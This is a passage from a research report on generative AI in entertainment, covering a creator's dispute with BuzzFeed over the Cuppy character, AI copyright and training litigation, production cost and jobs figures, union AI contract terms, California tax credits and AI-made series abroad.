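- Payment and credit: she would receive a share of licensing income and a "created by" credit on every new version.

A reversion clause would have been especially useful. BuzzFeed told WIRED it was taking "a dormant library series off the shelf", according to IBTimes UK. Under a three-year clause, the rights to a character dormant since 2023 would have reverted to Brantz sometime in 2026, perhaps too late for this deal but soon enough to affect the next one. However, BuzzFeed might have refused all of these terms, and a salaried illustrator has limited power to insist.

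### Whether an oral promise counts

An oral promise cannot give Brantz the copyright, because US law requires a signed document to transfer copyright ownership or to change who owns a work made for hire. But a promise to consult someone doesn't transfer ownership, so she could still argue that BuzzFeed broke an ordinary contract.

New York law would probably apply, since Brantz lives there and BuzzFeed long had its headquarters there. Courts there can enforce an oral agreement, but she would have to prove clear terms and show that she gave something in return. She might argue that she stayed in her job or kept developing Cuppy because of the assurances. New York also generally requires written evidence of an agreement that can't be completed within a year, and a promise never to do something could easily fall under that rule. An email might be enough, which is another reason the missing messages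 matter.

She says BuzzFeed promised not to act without her input, and BuzzFeed says it asked her to take part. If "input" meant only a chance to give her opinion, the company could argue that it kept its promise.

She could instead argue that she reasonably relied on a clear promise and was harmed as a result, an argument that can sometimes succeed without a full contract. To prove fraud, she would generally need to show that BuzzFeed did not intend to keep the promise when it made it. Her statement both supports and weakens that claim, since she says BuzzFeed lied to her but also that it gave its assurances "in good faith". Even if she won, a court would be more likely to award her money than to stop the series, and she would have to show what the broken promise cost her.

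### Whether Chikn Nuggit is a parallel

Less than three months before Amazon's announcement, another animator at BuzzFeed forced the company to back down. Kyra Kupetsky created the web series *Chikn Nuggit*, about a long-eared dog, at BuzzFeed's Animation Lab in 2020. She had earlier been the lead animator and voice of Cuppy, according to BuzzFeed Animation Lab's *Character Development Lead for Chikn Nuggit*. On 5 March 2026 she announced she was leaving because BuzzFeed would require "Chikn to be fed into AI for a project". She said everyone on the animation team opposed the plan, according to Comics Beat's *Chikn Nuggit creator Kyra Kupetsky leaves BuzzFeed to protest AI requirement*. Her posts soon disappeared, and she wrote that BuzzFeed seemed to be deleting them.

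Fans threatened to abandon the show, and BuzzFeed began talking to her. About a week after she quit, she announced that BuzzFeed would not use Chikn Nuggit in the AI project and that she would stay. The Daily Dot's *Bullying works* (2026) took its title from a Reddit user's explanation of the result.

Legally, the two cases are similar. Both women invented their characters while working for BuzzFeed, and a notice on Dashery's *Shop Official Merch by Chikn Nuggit* identifies the dog as a BuzzFeed trademark. Kupetsky may have had the weaker claim to ownership, because by 2020 she was working for a department set up to invent characters, whereas Brantz may have brought Cuppy from a private project.

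Kupetsky had much more bargaining power, though. She ran a show with new episodes three times a week, voiced its main character and could stop working. Clownfish TV puts the show's following at roughly 9 million. Brantz had left BuzzFeed years earlier and had no work to withhold from a dormant series. By the time she spoke out, BuzzFeed also had a deal with Amazon, which would have been harder to abandon than an unannounced plan. Kupetsky's success shows that an employee the audience loves can protect a character without owning it, but it wasn't good evidence that Brantz could do the same.

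The two disputes may concern the same project. Daniel I (2026), who organised a petition for Kupetsky, expected BuzzFeed's AI project to continue without Chikn Nuggit. Amazon planned to open its beta test that same month, so BuzzFeed may have offered Cuppy instead, though nobody involved appears to have confirmed this.

### Whether anyone can own AI-made pictures

BuzzFeed has the right to make a Cuppy series, but it may not own every picture in it, because US copyright protects only what a human creates. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested that rule by applying to register a picture and listing his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court agreed with the office in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which left the ruling in place without deciding the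 question.

Thaler pointed out that companies aren't human either, but they count as the authors of works made for hire. The appeals court answered that the law merely treats the company as the author, and a human still has to create the work. So BuzzFeed can be the legal author of a cupcake that Brantz drew, but not of one that a machine drew by itself.

The court did not decide how much a person has to contribute when using AI, because Thaler had named the machine as the sole author. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that people can use AI as a tool without losing copyright in what they create, but that with the technology then available, written instructions alone do not give them enough control over the result to claim copyright in it. In the Office's view, rewriting the instructions many times does not change this, because the person is mostly asking for another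 attempt and choosing the one they like.

People can still claim copyright in their own contributions. If an artist gives a model a drawing that remains recognisable in the output, copyright covers that visible part. It can also cover changes a person makes afterwards and a creative selection or arrangement of AI-made pieces. The office noted that a film with AI-generated effects or backgrounds can be protected as a whole, even if the effects and backgrounds aren't protected on their own.

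In the hypothetical shot of a badger slipping on a railway platform, the studio could claim copyright in the artist's character design and probably the animator's poses, where these remain visible in the finished frames. It could also claim the script, the voice recording and the editing. It probably could not claim the rainy station if a model made it from one sentence, unless an artist substantially repainted it. Without that repainting, a rival could probably copy the station as long as it left out the badger.

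BuzzFeed would have a strong case against anyone who reposted an episode, whatever a court thought of the backgrounds, because Cuppy was a well-known character long before the AI project. A repost would also copy the script and the actors' performances along with the AI-made pictures. Synnistry therefore goes much too far in treating any media made with AI as fair use or part of the public domain, and in predicting that BuzzFeed will struggle to stop people from reposting the series. A new character would be more vulnerable to copying if a studio had generated it from a few words, without a human drawing.

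Amazon therefore has a financial reason to record human input. US owners normally have to register a work before they can sue over copying, and the Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material if it is more than trivial. If an applicant knowingly fails to disclose it, a court may disregard the registration.

In 2025, evidence of the creative process helped the AI company Invoke register *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture its chief executive had assembled by repeatedly choosing and regenerating parts of an AI image. The Copyright Office first refused the application, then registered the picture after Invoke supplied a fuller explanation and a time-lapse video of the work. The registration covers only the selection and arrangement of the AI-made parts. A log from Project Nara could provide similar evidence for thousands of shots if it recorded the creative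 choices and not just the number of clicks.

Such a log has drawbacks for the company that keeps it. In a lawsuit, the other side could ask to see it and find the shots that came from a single instruction. A log that names the artist who drew a character is good evidence that the artist deserves credit, but if the artist was an employee, it also helps prove that the employer owns the drawing. A complete record of Brantz's working days at BuzzFeed, for example, might have hurt her case.

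### Whether developers may train on others' work

A company can own everything in its finished series even if it used a model whose developer copied other people's films without permission. Clownfish TV, which is not a strong source, says the outside models used in Nara include Kling AI, a Chinese video generator. Amazon's release doesn't name any outside models, so it remains unclear whose training data the three series depend on.

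In the US, AI developers mostly rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was taken and the effect on the market for the original. Developers argue that training a model on pictures uses them for a new purpose, to learn patterns. Copyright owners answer that the model's output competes with the pictures it learned from, and that developers could have paid for a licence.

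Two federal judges in California took different views of that argument in cases about books in the same week of June 2025. According to Wallis (2025), Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic could train its AI on books it had legally bought. He did not excuse the company's library of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with the authors. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* puts Anthropic's potential liability at more than $1 trillion had the case gone to trial.

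Alsup compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because teaching children does not let one person produce countless competing works. Meta still won because the authors presented too little evidence of market harm, but Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal. His reasoning is more useful to illustrators than Alsup's, because they can point to commissions they lost when clients used generated pictures instead.

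The most important case for Hollywood is against Midjourney, an image generator. Disney and Universal sued it in June 2025, calling it a "bottomless pit of plagiarism". Warner Bros. Discovery sued in September over characters including Batman and Bugs Bunny. In November the court combined the cases and asked the companies to try mediation, according to Graphic Policy's *Court Suggests Disney v. Midjourney Go to Mediation* (2025).

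The studios object to both the training and the generated images. The images are easier to show a jury, because anyone can compare a generated Batman with the original. But Bloomberg Government noted that outputs vary, so the studios may have to argue over each image separately. A lawyer it quoted also warned that a generated image may be only a step towards the user's finished work.

Midjourney says that its system learns much as people learn to draw and that its users are at fault for any infringement. It also claims that dozens of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025). An employee's subscription, however, doesn't give Midjourney permission to copy the employer's films. In June 2026 a judge ordered the studios to hand over some data on their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's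 broader requests, Law360 reported.

By August, Midjourney and the studios were disputing whether the company could be held responsible for what its users make. Midjourney asked the court for judgment on the studios' claims. Disney and Warner replied that it had failed to address vicarious infringement, in which a company profits from copying that it could control. They also said they had described plenty of evidence that Midjourney intended to encourage copying, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). No final ruling appears to have followed. The same studios are suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. That case is closer to what Nara does because it concerns video.

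The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz had sued Midjourney, Stability AI and DeviantArt earlier, in January 2023. Other artists later joined them, and the plaintiffs added the video company Runway as a defendant. A judge let the main copyright claims proceed in August 2024, and the court later scheduled the trial for 2027. The artists want to represent others whose work the companies used, so a victory could also benefit people who cannot afford to sue.

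If the studios or the artists win, the ruling could force a supplier to pay for licences, retrain its model or withdraw it, possibly in the middle of a production. Amazon would not automatically owe money for having used an unlawfully trained model, but it could be liable for infringement if a series copied protected parts of someone's work, however the developer had trained the model.

Brantz would gain little from these cases in her dispute over Cuppy. They protect whoever owns the copyright, and if that is BuzzFeed, the company can train a model on her cupcake drawings or let another company do so. Artists who own their work would have a better claim against a developer that copied it, but not against someone who only imitates their style, because copyright does not protect style.

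## Whether AI production cuts costs, and what it does to jobs

AI has already made some effects scenes much cheaper. The best-known example is Amazon's *House of David*, a drama about the biblical king. Nobody has published figures showing similar savings for a whole animated series. Cheaper shows don't necessarily lead to more work.

### What AI saved on *House of David*

Jon Erwin, the creator of *House of David*, used AI for 73 of the first season's 850 effects shots, according to Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*. The second season has 350 to 400 AI-generated images, many of them in battle scenes, according to TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI*.

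The clearest figure for speed comes from a first-season sequence about the origins of the giant Goliath. Erwin told Runway, which makes one of the video generators he used, that his team finished it in a couple of weeks and that traditional methods would have taken four or five months. Runway published the interview to promote its product, and the four or five months is only an estimate. The estimate is believable because the sequence has rain, smoke, wind and feathered wings, which take effects artists a long time to build.

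The main source for cost is Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season of *House of David*. According to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*, he said each episode cost less than $5 million, while studios had assumed the show would need $12 million to $15 million. Erwin declined to give the budgets. If Thomas is right, the show cost at most about two fifths of what studios expected.

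AI probably explains only part of that difference. Chattaway reports in *Newsbites* that Erwin said the entire first season cost less than one episode of some larger streaming shows. AI made fewer than one in eleven of that season's effects shots, so other things must also have kept the cost down, perhaps filming in Greece and casting few highly paid stars.

Without AI, Amazon would probably not have paid $15 million an episode. Executives first told Erwin to come up with a smaller idea, and he told WIRED that he couldn't afford to stage some of the battles. The realistic alternative was a $5 million episode with smaller battles, or no series at all. AI gave Erwin more spectacle for his money, but it didn't free up $10 million an episode for Amazon to spend on other shows.

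### Other productions with figures

Erwin went much further with *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-episode prequel that reached Prime Video in May 2026. He filmed it in one week with a crew of 100, entirely on a soundstage in Culver City. The crew used cardboard boxes as palace columns, and AI added the carvings. The set had room for 20 extras, and AI added hundreds more. Erwin generated the water for the parting of the Red Sea in less than an hour and tried 18 versions. He projected a tidal wave onto a wall of screens so that Ben Kingsley, who plays Moses, could react to it.

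Erwin told the Miami Herald that he can work three to five times faster this way, at less than 30% of the cost. He gave no budget for *Moses*, so we can check only the speed. He wrote the script in January and viewers could watch the result in May, which is very fast for a costume drama.

Ryan Kavanaugh, whose company is producing Doug Liman's thriller *Bitcoin*, told the AI on the Lot conference that AI had reduced the film's budget from $150 million to $70 million, Screen Global Production reported. Of the $70 million, $40 million was "below the line", which covers the crew, sets, equipment and effects. The other $30 million presumably pays mostly for the writers, director, producers and main cast. If they would have cost the same without AI, AI cut everything else by two thirds, from $120 million to $40 million, but the whole budget by only slightly more than half.

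Kavanaugh was trying to sell the film at the time, and nobody spent the $150 million. Some buyers told the same publication that the price was high and that they wanted to see the finished film first.

AFP's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reports that the historical feature *Young Washington* had grossed more than $40 million by July 2026, double what it cost to make, which puts its budget at roughly $20 million. AFP calls it the first feature made with Erwin's method of filming real actors and surrounding them with AI-generated sets. Showing that the method saved money would require comparing this budget with that of a similar film made conventionally.

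Netflix has used generative AI on about 300 titles, mostly after filming, AFP reported. Its co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said the work was faster and better than with older methods, but he did not say how much it saved. Netflix's experience suggests that studios find AI useful for particular tasks, such as a complicated shot, well before they can use it to make an entire show.

### From a pilot to a full season

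All of these examples are live action, but the fund's three series are animated. The only public evidence of efficiency for the animated series is the pilot timetable of five weeks, or eight in some reports.

Making a season is partly easier than making a pilot, because the team can reuse the character designs, any rigs and the fine-tuned models. But each new episode needs its own script and soundtrack, and the characters have to look the same throughout the season. The crew also has to fix faults that a few executives might forgive in a pilot but paying viewers would not.

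If one team needed five weeks for every episode, a ten-episode season would take 50 weeks, which is quick but not revolutionary. Reusing the designs might reduce that to three weeks an episode, or 30 weeks in all. Amazon could also run several teams at once, but it would have to pay them all.

Improving picture quality adds more steps. According to TheWrap, Erwin combined image generators, video generators and separate tools that increase resolution, and was using 10 to 15 core tools by the end of the second season. A shot that looks fine on a phone may need a lot of this extra work before it looks good on a large television.

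The savings on *House of David* and *Moses* are also an imperfect guide to animation. Erwin saved money on sets, travel and crowds, none of which a cartoon needs. Most of an animated series' budget goes to the people who make it. If wages account for 80% of the cost, a producer would have to cut wage spending by at least three quarters to bring the total down to a fifth, even if the computing and everything else were free. For animation, then, Cheng's most optimistic cost figure is largely a forecast that each show will need far less paid work.

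### How much work cheaper shows provide

With the budget for one show, a studio can make two if the cost per show falls to half, or five if it falls to a fifth. Total hours of work will still fall if each show needs less than half the labour it did before in the first case, or less than a fifth in the second.

If a studio spends *B* a year and each show costs *c*, it makes *B/c* shows. If a share *s* of each show's budget goes on wages and a week of work costs *w*, each show provides *sc/w* weeks of work. Multiplying the two gives *Bs/w* weeks of work a year, which doesn't depend on the cost of a show. The amount of work, like total pay, depends on the studio's budget and the share spent on wages, but it also falls if a week of work becomes more expensive.

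The number of jobs can change quite differently. The invented example below assumes a yearly budget of $100 million and a cost of $3,000 per person per week.

| Method | Shows | Share spent on wages | People per show | Weeks per person | Jobs filled | Total weeks of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5 | 60% | 100 | 40 | 500 | 20,000 |
| Half the cost, same wage share | 10 | 60% | 80 | 25 | 800 | 20,000 |
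| Half the cost, lower wage share | 10 | 45% | 60 | 25 | 600 | 15,000 |
| A fifth of the cost, lower wage share | 25 | 45% | 40 | 15 | 1,000 | 15,000 |

In the last row, the studio fills twice as many jobs as before but provides a quarter less work. Cheng could truthfully say that AI had doubled the number of jobs, even though the average crew member would earn less.

The difference also affects health coverage. From July 2027, a Hollywood writer will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for the union's health plan, according to the Writers Guild of America (WGA). A writer who does four short jobs in a year at $10,000 each won't qualify.

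To get back to 20,000 weeks in the last row, the studio would have to spend a third more. If people with AI skills also cost 20% more per week, the total increase would be 60%. Higher pay is plausible for at least some of them. Broadcast International reported that AI Studios was offering creative executives up to $183,900 a year for live-action work, but it wanted at least five years' experience, which a laid-off junior artist wouldn't have.

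Amazon's spending on films has grown. In November, Amazon put the production cost of its 133 films from 2022 to 2026 at $5.22 billion, compared with $2.6 billion for the 122 films that Amazon and MGM released in the previous five years. Cheng's supporters can fairly say that assuming a fixed budget is too pessimistic for Amazon.

But the number of films rose by only 9%, while the average cost rose from about $21 million to $39 million. Amazon spent nearly all the extra money on making more expensive films, which is the opposite of Cheng's plan. Amazon also treats production costs as money paid to cast and crew. This isn't quite accurate, because productions also rent equipment and locations, and it will become less accurate if computing takes a growing share of the budget.

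Erwin's productions suggest that the work per episode might fall sharply. He told the NATPE conference that 600 people worked on the first season of *House of David*, which had eight episodes. If they worked an average of ten weeks each, which is a guess, each episode took 750 weeks of work. The *Moses* shoot took about 33 weeks of work an episode. Erwin hasn't said how many people worked on *Moses* before and after filming, but they would have to add more than 700 weeks of work an episode to match *House of David*.

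Erwin was asked about the extras whom AI had displaced, and he replied that without AI "Moses" would "have never been made". That is a good answer if Amazon would not otherwise have spent the money, but if it would have ordered a different series, the people who would have made that series lost work.

Los Angeles could still gain jobs. The first season of *House of David* employed people in Greece, but *Moses* employed them in Culver City. Hollywood has long sent laborious effects work to India and other lower-wage countries, particularly rotoscoping, which means tracing a figure frame by frame to separate it from the background. If AI does the tracing, many of the lost jobs will be in India. Cheng's promise to Los Angeles is therefore easier to believe than his claim about jobs in general.

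### Why Los Angeles lost so many jobs

Hannan (2026) reports in *AI & the Film Industry* that production jobs fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. The Miami Herald reports a 30% drop in entertainment jobs from the 2022 peak. The figures presumably cover different groups of workers.

AI can't have caused most of it. ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022, and *House of David*, which premiered in 2025, was among the first major series to use AI-generated footage. By then the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023 had stopped most production for months. Streaming companies had cut back after years of spending heavily to win subscribers, and producers had moved shoots to places with lower costs or better tax breaks. The wildfires of January 2025 made things worse.

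Erwin mostly blames rising costs and slow production, and calls AI "an antidote to job loss" because cheaper shows are more likely to be approved. The filmmaker Justine Bateman told WIRED that the technology solves a problem Hollywood doesn't have: "We have more workers than we have jobs." She is right that there is no shortage of crew, but Erwin is describing a shortage of affordable projects. The weakness in his argument is that AI productions are approved partly because they hire fewer of the people who are waiting for work.

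AI may be doing more damage now. Screen Global Production wrote in June that people in the industry already understood AI to be affecting animation jobs, but gave no numbers. The best-known forecast, from January 2024, was that AI could eliminate 62,000 entertainment jobs within three years, including work in 3D modelling and character and setting design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild board defends contract deal as some members critique AI terms* (2024).

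The Animation Guild and three other groups that represent artists commissioned that study, so they had a reason to want people to take the threat seriously. The researchers surveyed industry leaders, so the study shows what employers expected rather than what they did. The three years are almost over, but even if Hollywood has lost that many jobs, the total alone couldn't show how many of them AI eliminated.

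### Whether earlier tools are a good guide

Albie Hecht, who is making *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, said at AI on the Lot that people had also feared 3D and computer-generated images, but that both had created jobs. He said AI could help animators who don't know how to model or rig a character, and he expected many of the new jobs to be in Los Angeles.

Hecht is right about the overall history. Computer graphics led to large new professions, and the credits of an effects film now list hundreds of artists whose jobs did not exist in 1985. But studios used computers mainly to make more elaborate films, and raised their budgets to pay for them. Amazon is promoting AI as a way to make each show for less money. The example of computer graphics therefore supports Hecht's argument only if cheap AI shows attract so many viewers that total spending rises too.

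The new jobs also often went to different people. Disney closed its hand-drawn animation studio in Florida in 2004, and an animator who had spent twenty years drawing with a pencil could not easily switch to computer animation. Hecht's own example has the same problem, because an animator who can rig a character with AI no longer needs to hire a rigger. Hecht seemed to recognise the danger, since he urged animators to master AI soon, "before it uses you as a tool."

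### The actors' and writers' contracts

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, agreed a new contract with the major studios in May 2026 that runs until June 2030. Its most important AI rule concerns "Synthetics", AI-made performers that pass for real people. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the studios agree to strongly favour human performers and not to use a Synthetic in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" to the production. They must also notify the union and bargain with it. If a studio breaks the rules, the union can seek more in damages than a human actor would have earned, which reduces the financial incentive to break them.

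TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* noted that the contract does not define "significant additional value". A producer might argue that an AI actor who can be 20 in one scene and 80 in the next adds such value. The union could answer that a human actor with digital ageing would do just as well, and an arbitrator may have to decide.

This rule would probably not protect anyone on the fund's three series. A Synthetic must give the clear impression of a real performer and must not have a human voice, and a cartoon cupcake with a human voice meets neither condition.

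Voice actors in television cartoons have a separate contract. It requires producers to notify the union and bargain whenever they use a synthetic voice instead of an actor, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024). The contract ran until 30 June 2026, as SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Television Animation Agreement* states, and the union does not appear to have announced a successor. In the US, most terms of an expired union contract usually continue while both sides negotiate.

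The WGA's new contract began on 2 May 2026 and lasts four years. It keeps the protections writers won in the 2023 strike, under which studios can't require writers to use AI and must disclose any AI-written material they give them. But it would do little to help the writers of the three series, because the WGA covers few animated shows.

Both new contracts require studios to notify the union when they license members' work for training certain AI systems. The actors' contract covers licences to unaffiliated companies whose systems are available to the public, while the writers' contract covers licences for training commercial systems. Amazon trains its in-house models on its own library and doesn't sell access to them, so it probably doesn't have to notify either union.

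### What animation workers can refuse

The Animation Guild's members approved their current master agreement with 76.1% of the vote, according to *The Animation Guild Ratifies New AMPTP Contract*. The agreement expires on 31 July 2027. Three members of the guild's negotiating committee had opposed it because they considered the AI terms too weak. One of them, the director Michael Rianda, complained that the guild had won no minimum crew sizes to protect jobs from AI. The guild's board replied that contracts alone couldn't solve the problem and that much larger unions hadn't solved it either.

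Under the Animation Guild agreement, animators can't opt out of using generative AI or stop a studio from training models on their work, according to *3 Animation Guild Leaders to Vote Against New Contract*. The agreement sets a minimum of three writers for a television series, but a studio can avoid this minimum by hiring one writer or one team for the whole show.

The Animation Guild's *Memorandum of Agreement of September 24, 2025* (2025) with Sony Pictures Animation has a detailed AI clause. It still contains unfilled references to the studios' joint bargaining group, which suggests that someone copied much of it from the master agreement. The Animation Guild (2026) has almost the same wording on notice and consultation in a contract with Disney. The main terms of the Sony clause are:

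- The studio may require employees to use AI, including for creative work.
- It must give written notice in advance to anyone who might have to use generative AI.
- An employee may ask for a consultation and suggest alternatives, if the schedule allows time for one.
- The studio may not make employees write prompts in a way that costs another covered employee a job.
- An arbitrator can award money for a violation but cannot restrict the use of any AI system.

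The ban on harmful prompting is the strongest of these protections, but it would be hard to enforce because job losses are hard to trace to a particular prompt. A studio is more likely to hire four background painters instead of ten for its next series than to dismiss one as soon as a colleague uses AI.

The Sony contract also provides displacement pay for people who permanently lose their jobs to new technology. Someone with five to nine qualifying years gets three weeks' pay, and a year normally qualifies only if the person worked at least 200 days for the company. Many animators move from studio to studio and would get nothing. The studio can test AI temporarily under real working conditions without owing this pay. If a similar contract had applied to Amazon's beta, the pilots could well have counted as tests.

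It isn't known whether a union contract covers the animators on the three series. The Animation Guild's *Contracts & Wages* lists no separate agreement with Amazon, BuzzFeed or pocket.watch, though it lists the Skybound company that makes *Invincible*, another animated Prime Video series. It doesn't list the companies that have signed the master agreement. Coverage seems to depend on who produces a show, so *Cupcake & Friends* and *Love, Diana Music Hunters* could have different terms.

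The guild and its parent crew union, IATSE, can seek stronger terms in 2027. Hannan recommends minimum crew sizes and wants IATSE to make production with AI as expensive as production without it. Minimum crews would preserve jobs on each show but remove much of the saving. A studio might respond by making fewer shows or ordering them from companies without a union contract.

### What California's tax credit now admits

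California has already met part of Cheng's demand for incentives that suit smaller productions. In July 2025 the state raised the yearly total for its film and television tax credit from $330 million to $750 million and increased the standard credit for many productions to 35% of eligible spending. It also opened the programme to animated films and series, and to shows with episodes of about 20 minutes. The rules do not appear to exclude or favour productions that use AI.

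The fund's series could still have trouble qualifying. California has long required a series to cost at least $1 million an episode, and a very cheap cartoon might fall below that. Amazon has also not said how long the episodes are, where the animators work or whether anyone has applied.

An AI production has another disadvantage, because California ranks applicants mainly by how much they will pay eligible workers per dollar of credit. Suppose two shows each have $10 million in eligible spending and ask for $3.5 million in credit. The first pays $7 million in wages, or $2 per dollar of credit. The second pays $3 million in wages and spends the rest on services and computing, which works out to about 86 cents per dollar of credit, so it will probably rank far lower. Computing outside California might not count as eligible spending.

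To get the "AI assisted" incentives he proposed, Cheng would have to persuade California either to give less weight to wages per dollar of incentives or to set aside money for productions that pay less in wages.

### The figures that would decide it

Amazon could settle much of the argument about costs by publishing the budget of one finished season, including discarded takes, manual repairs and computing at the full AWS price. A discount from AWS to its sister company would make AI look cheaper than it is for everyone else. The fairest comparison would be with a conventional series of the same length and style.

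The argument about jobs needs figures for the whole studio over several years:

- total spending on films and series;
- the amounts that go on wages and on computing;
- weeks of paid work, as well as the number of people hired;
- the number of beginners among them;
- where they live.

Employment data by occupation would help separate AI from the other causes of Hollywood's slump. Strikes and cancelled shows hurt nearly everyone. If AI is the cause, storyboard artists, background painters and effects artists should lose more work than drivers and electricians on productions of the same kind.

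Studios will have some of this information before the public does. Under the Sony contract, the guild can ask for a meeting twice a year to discuss how AI has affected jobs, including entry-level hiring, but everyone who attends for the guild must sign a confidentiality agreement. California is a more promising source because it publishes estimates of spending and employment for productions that receive its tax credit. If Amazon applies for the credit for one of the fund's series, the public may learn roughly how many people it takes to make an AI cartoon.

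## AI-made series abroad and how audiences have received them

None of the fund's series has reached viewers, so the closest evidence on whether audiences accept AI-made shows comes from abroad, mainly India and Turkey. One panel at AI on the Lot argued that other countries are already more open to AI than Hollywood is.

### The panel's claim

Roger Cheng, in *Hollywood’s AI Aversion Could Have Consequences for the Next Generation*, described the discussion, which he moderated as managing editor of TheWrap. (Albert Cheng, the head of AI Studios, is a different person.) The speakers were:

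- Richard Chuang, who co-founded Pacific Data Images, an early computer animation studio that later became part of DreamWorks.
- Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, who joined the Indian media company JioStar in 2026 as its senior vice president for generative AI.
- Mrinalini Rao, who heads research in international markets at Google.
- Christian Schussler, who runs Reimagine Studios, a Norwegian AI studio.

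All four panelists work in or with the technology, and at least three have employers that benefit if artists and viewers accept it. None of the four represented a union.

In India, JioStar had already released a series that the panel described as fully AI-generated. Rao said South Korea's government was preparing an AI textbook for students. Schussler said Norway's good schools had helped people take a more nuanced view of AI. Chuang contrasted this with a school in Northern California where students had signed a petition to ban AI. He blamed misinformation and teachers who don't understand AI, and wanted universities to hold AI classes for their professors.

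These examples aren't directly comparable. A released series shows what a broadcaster's executives want, and a textbook shows what a government wants, but neither shows what animators or viewers think. Hollywood executives are keen on AI too, since Amazon built Nara and Netflix has used generative AI on about 300 titles. South Korea is also a weak example, though Rao may have meant a different book from the AI-powered digital textbooks the country introduced in March 2025. Parliament took away their official textbook status that August, after many teachers and parents had objected.

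Chuang's explanation is somewhat persuasive, because people do misunderstand what AI can do. But the artists who criticized Amazon's series mostly objected to lost work and to training without consent, and learning how the models work would not necessarily change their minds.

### Local stories and the pictures behind them

The panel's best argument was that AI lets people tell stories that nobody would otherwise pay for. Bugaj gave the example of "furries who love Star Trek" (furries are fans of animal characters with human traits). He said no studio would spend $100 million on a film for them, but somebody could make something cheaper. If each fan brings in $5, a $100 million film needs 20 million fans to cover its cost, while a $500,000 film needs 100,000. However, even a cheap *Star Trek* film needs permission from the company that owns *Star Trek*.

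Bugaj also described a feature by a Malaysian filmmaker about domestic violence and LGBTQ+ people. He said the filmmaker would have been arrested over the subject if local censors had reviewed the film, but international festivals showed it. AI presumably helped because the filmmaker didn't need a cast and crew, who would have shared the danger.

Mert Can Altun, a 24-year-old Turkish director, is a similar example. He has cerebral palsy and dystonia, a disorder that causes involuntary muscle contractions, and can't operate a camera. He makes films with AI tools, using one hand and three fingers. The Antalya Golden Orange festival screened one of them out of competition in 2026, according to Son Dakika's *Kamera kullanamayan genç yönetmen filmini yapay zekayla çekti, Altın Portakal'da gösterime girdi* (2026). He couldn't direct in this way without AI, so the usual complaint about replacing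 a crew is much weaker in his case.

Most beginners have cheap options other than AI. Curry Barker made the horror film *Obsession* for $750,000, and it has taken more than $300 million worldwide, according to *How Hollywood’s youngest filmmakers are exposing Gen Z’s real problem with AI* (Litman, 2026). Litman, a consultant at the advertising agency Ogilvy, credits the film's success to a distinctive voice and the audience Barker had built on YouTube. *Obsession* is an exception, since most cheap films earn very little, with or without AI.

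Local stories also need images that fit the place. Roger Cheng notes that American models are trained mostly on Western images, while the increasingly popular Chinese models may lean towards Chinese ones. Someone who asks for a village wedding in Kerala may therefore get a generic "Indian" wedding with the wrong clothes and faces. Rewording the request helps only if the model was trained on images of the right ones.

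Rao said India was building a national model with local data. The Nigerian artist Malik Afegbua, who had the same trouble with tools such as Midjourney, has talked about an African model. Schussler is working with Norway's government to train his models on the collection of the national library, which receives a copy of everything published in the country. This is simple for works from the 1700s, but having a copy of a recent work doesn't mean the author has agreed to the training, so a national model could lead to the same dispute over consent.

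### *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*

JioStar's series retells the Mahabharata, the ancient Indian epic about a war between two branches of a royal family. JioStar made it with Collective Media Network and released it on the streaming service JioHotstar on 25 October 2025 (JioStar, 2025). It premiered on the television channel Star Plus a day later.

Reports differ on how much of the series was made with AI. 123telugu's *OTT* (2025) described it as made entirely with AI. Moniz (2025), in *AI meets mythology*, called it an "AI-powered animated production" without traditional human actors in the lead roles, which does not rule out human voices or people in smaller parts. The series had a human director. JioStar calls it "AI-powered", which could mean almost any amount of AI.

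The series had more than 6.5 million video views on its first day and about 2.1 times the platform's average reach, according to AnimationXpress' *JioHotstar’s AI-powered ‘Mahabharat’*, which called this the platform's biggest opening day for a long-running show. Moniz reported 26.5 million views after just over two weeks.

All of these figures come from the company and count views rather than viewers, and JioStar does not appear to have said how long someone has to watch before a view counts. The platform average presumably also includes small, little-promoted shows, whereas JioStar heavily promoted this one and almost every Indian knows the story. A better comparison would be the opening of another big mythological series made conventionally.

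The series was planned to run for 100 episodes. Mewayz's *Mahabharat*, a database page and not a strong source, lists 27, the last from 11 April 2026, and marks the series as still in production. That is about one episode a week up to April. JioStar does not appear to have published viewing figures for the later episodes. Those would be a better measure of acceptance than first-day figures, because many people watch the first day out of curiosity.

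Opinions were divided. IWMBuzz's *Mahabharat Ek Dharmayudh Review* (2025) called the series "a visual feast" and praised its costumes and sense of scale. Devendra Fadnavis, chief minister of Maharashtra, also praised it, though IANS's *Maharashtra CM Devendra Fadnavis praises AI-Powered ‘Mahabharat* indicates that he was responding to the trailer. Online, the trailer drew a backlash, but the first episode won people over. By 3 November, after two episodes, 123telugu was reporting another backlash and mixed reactions.

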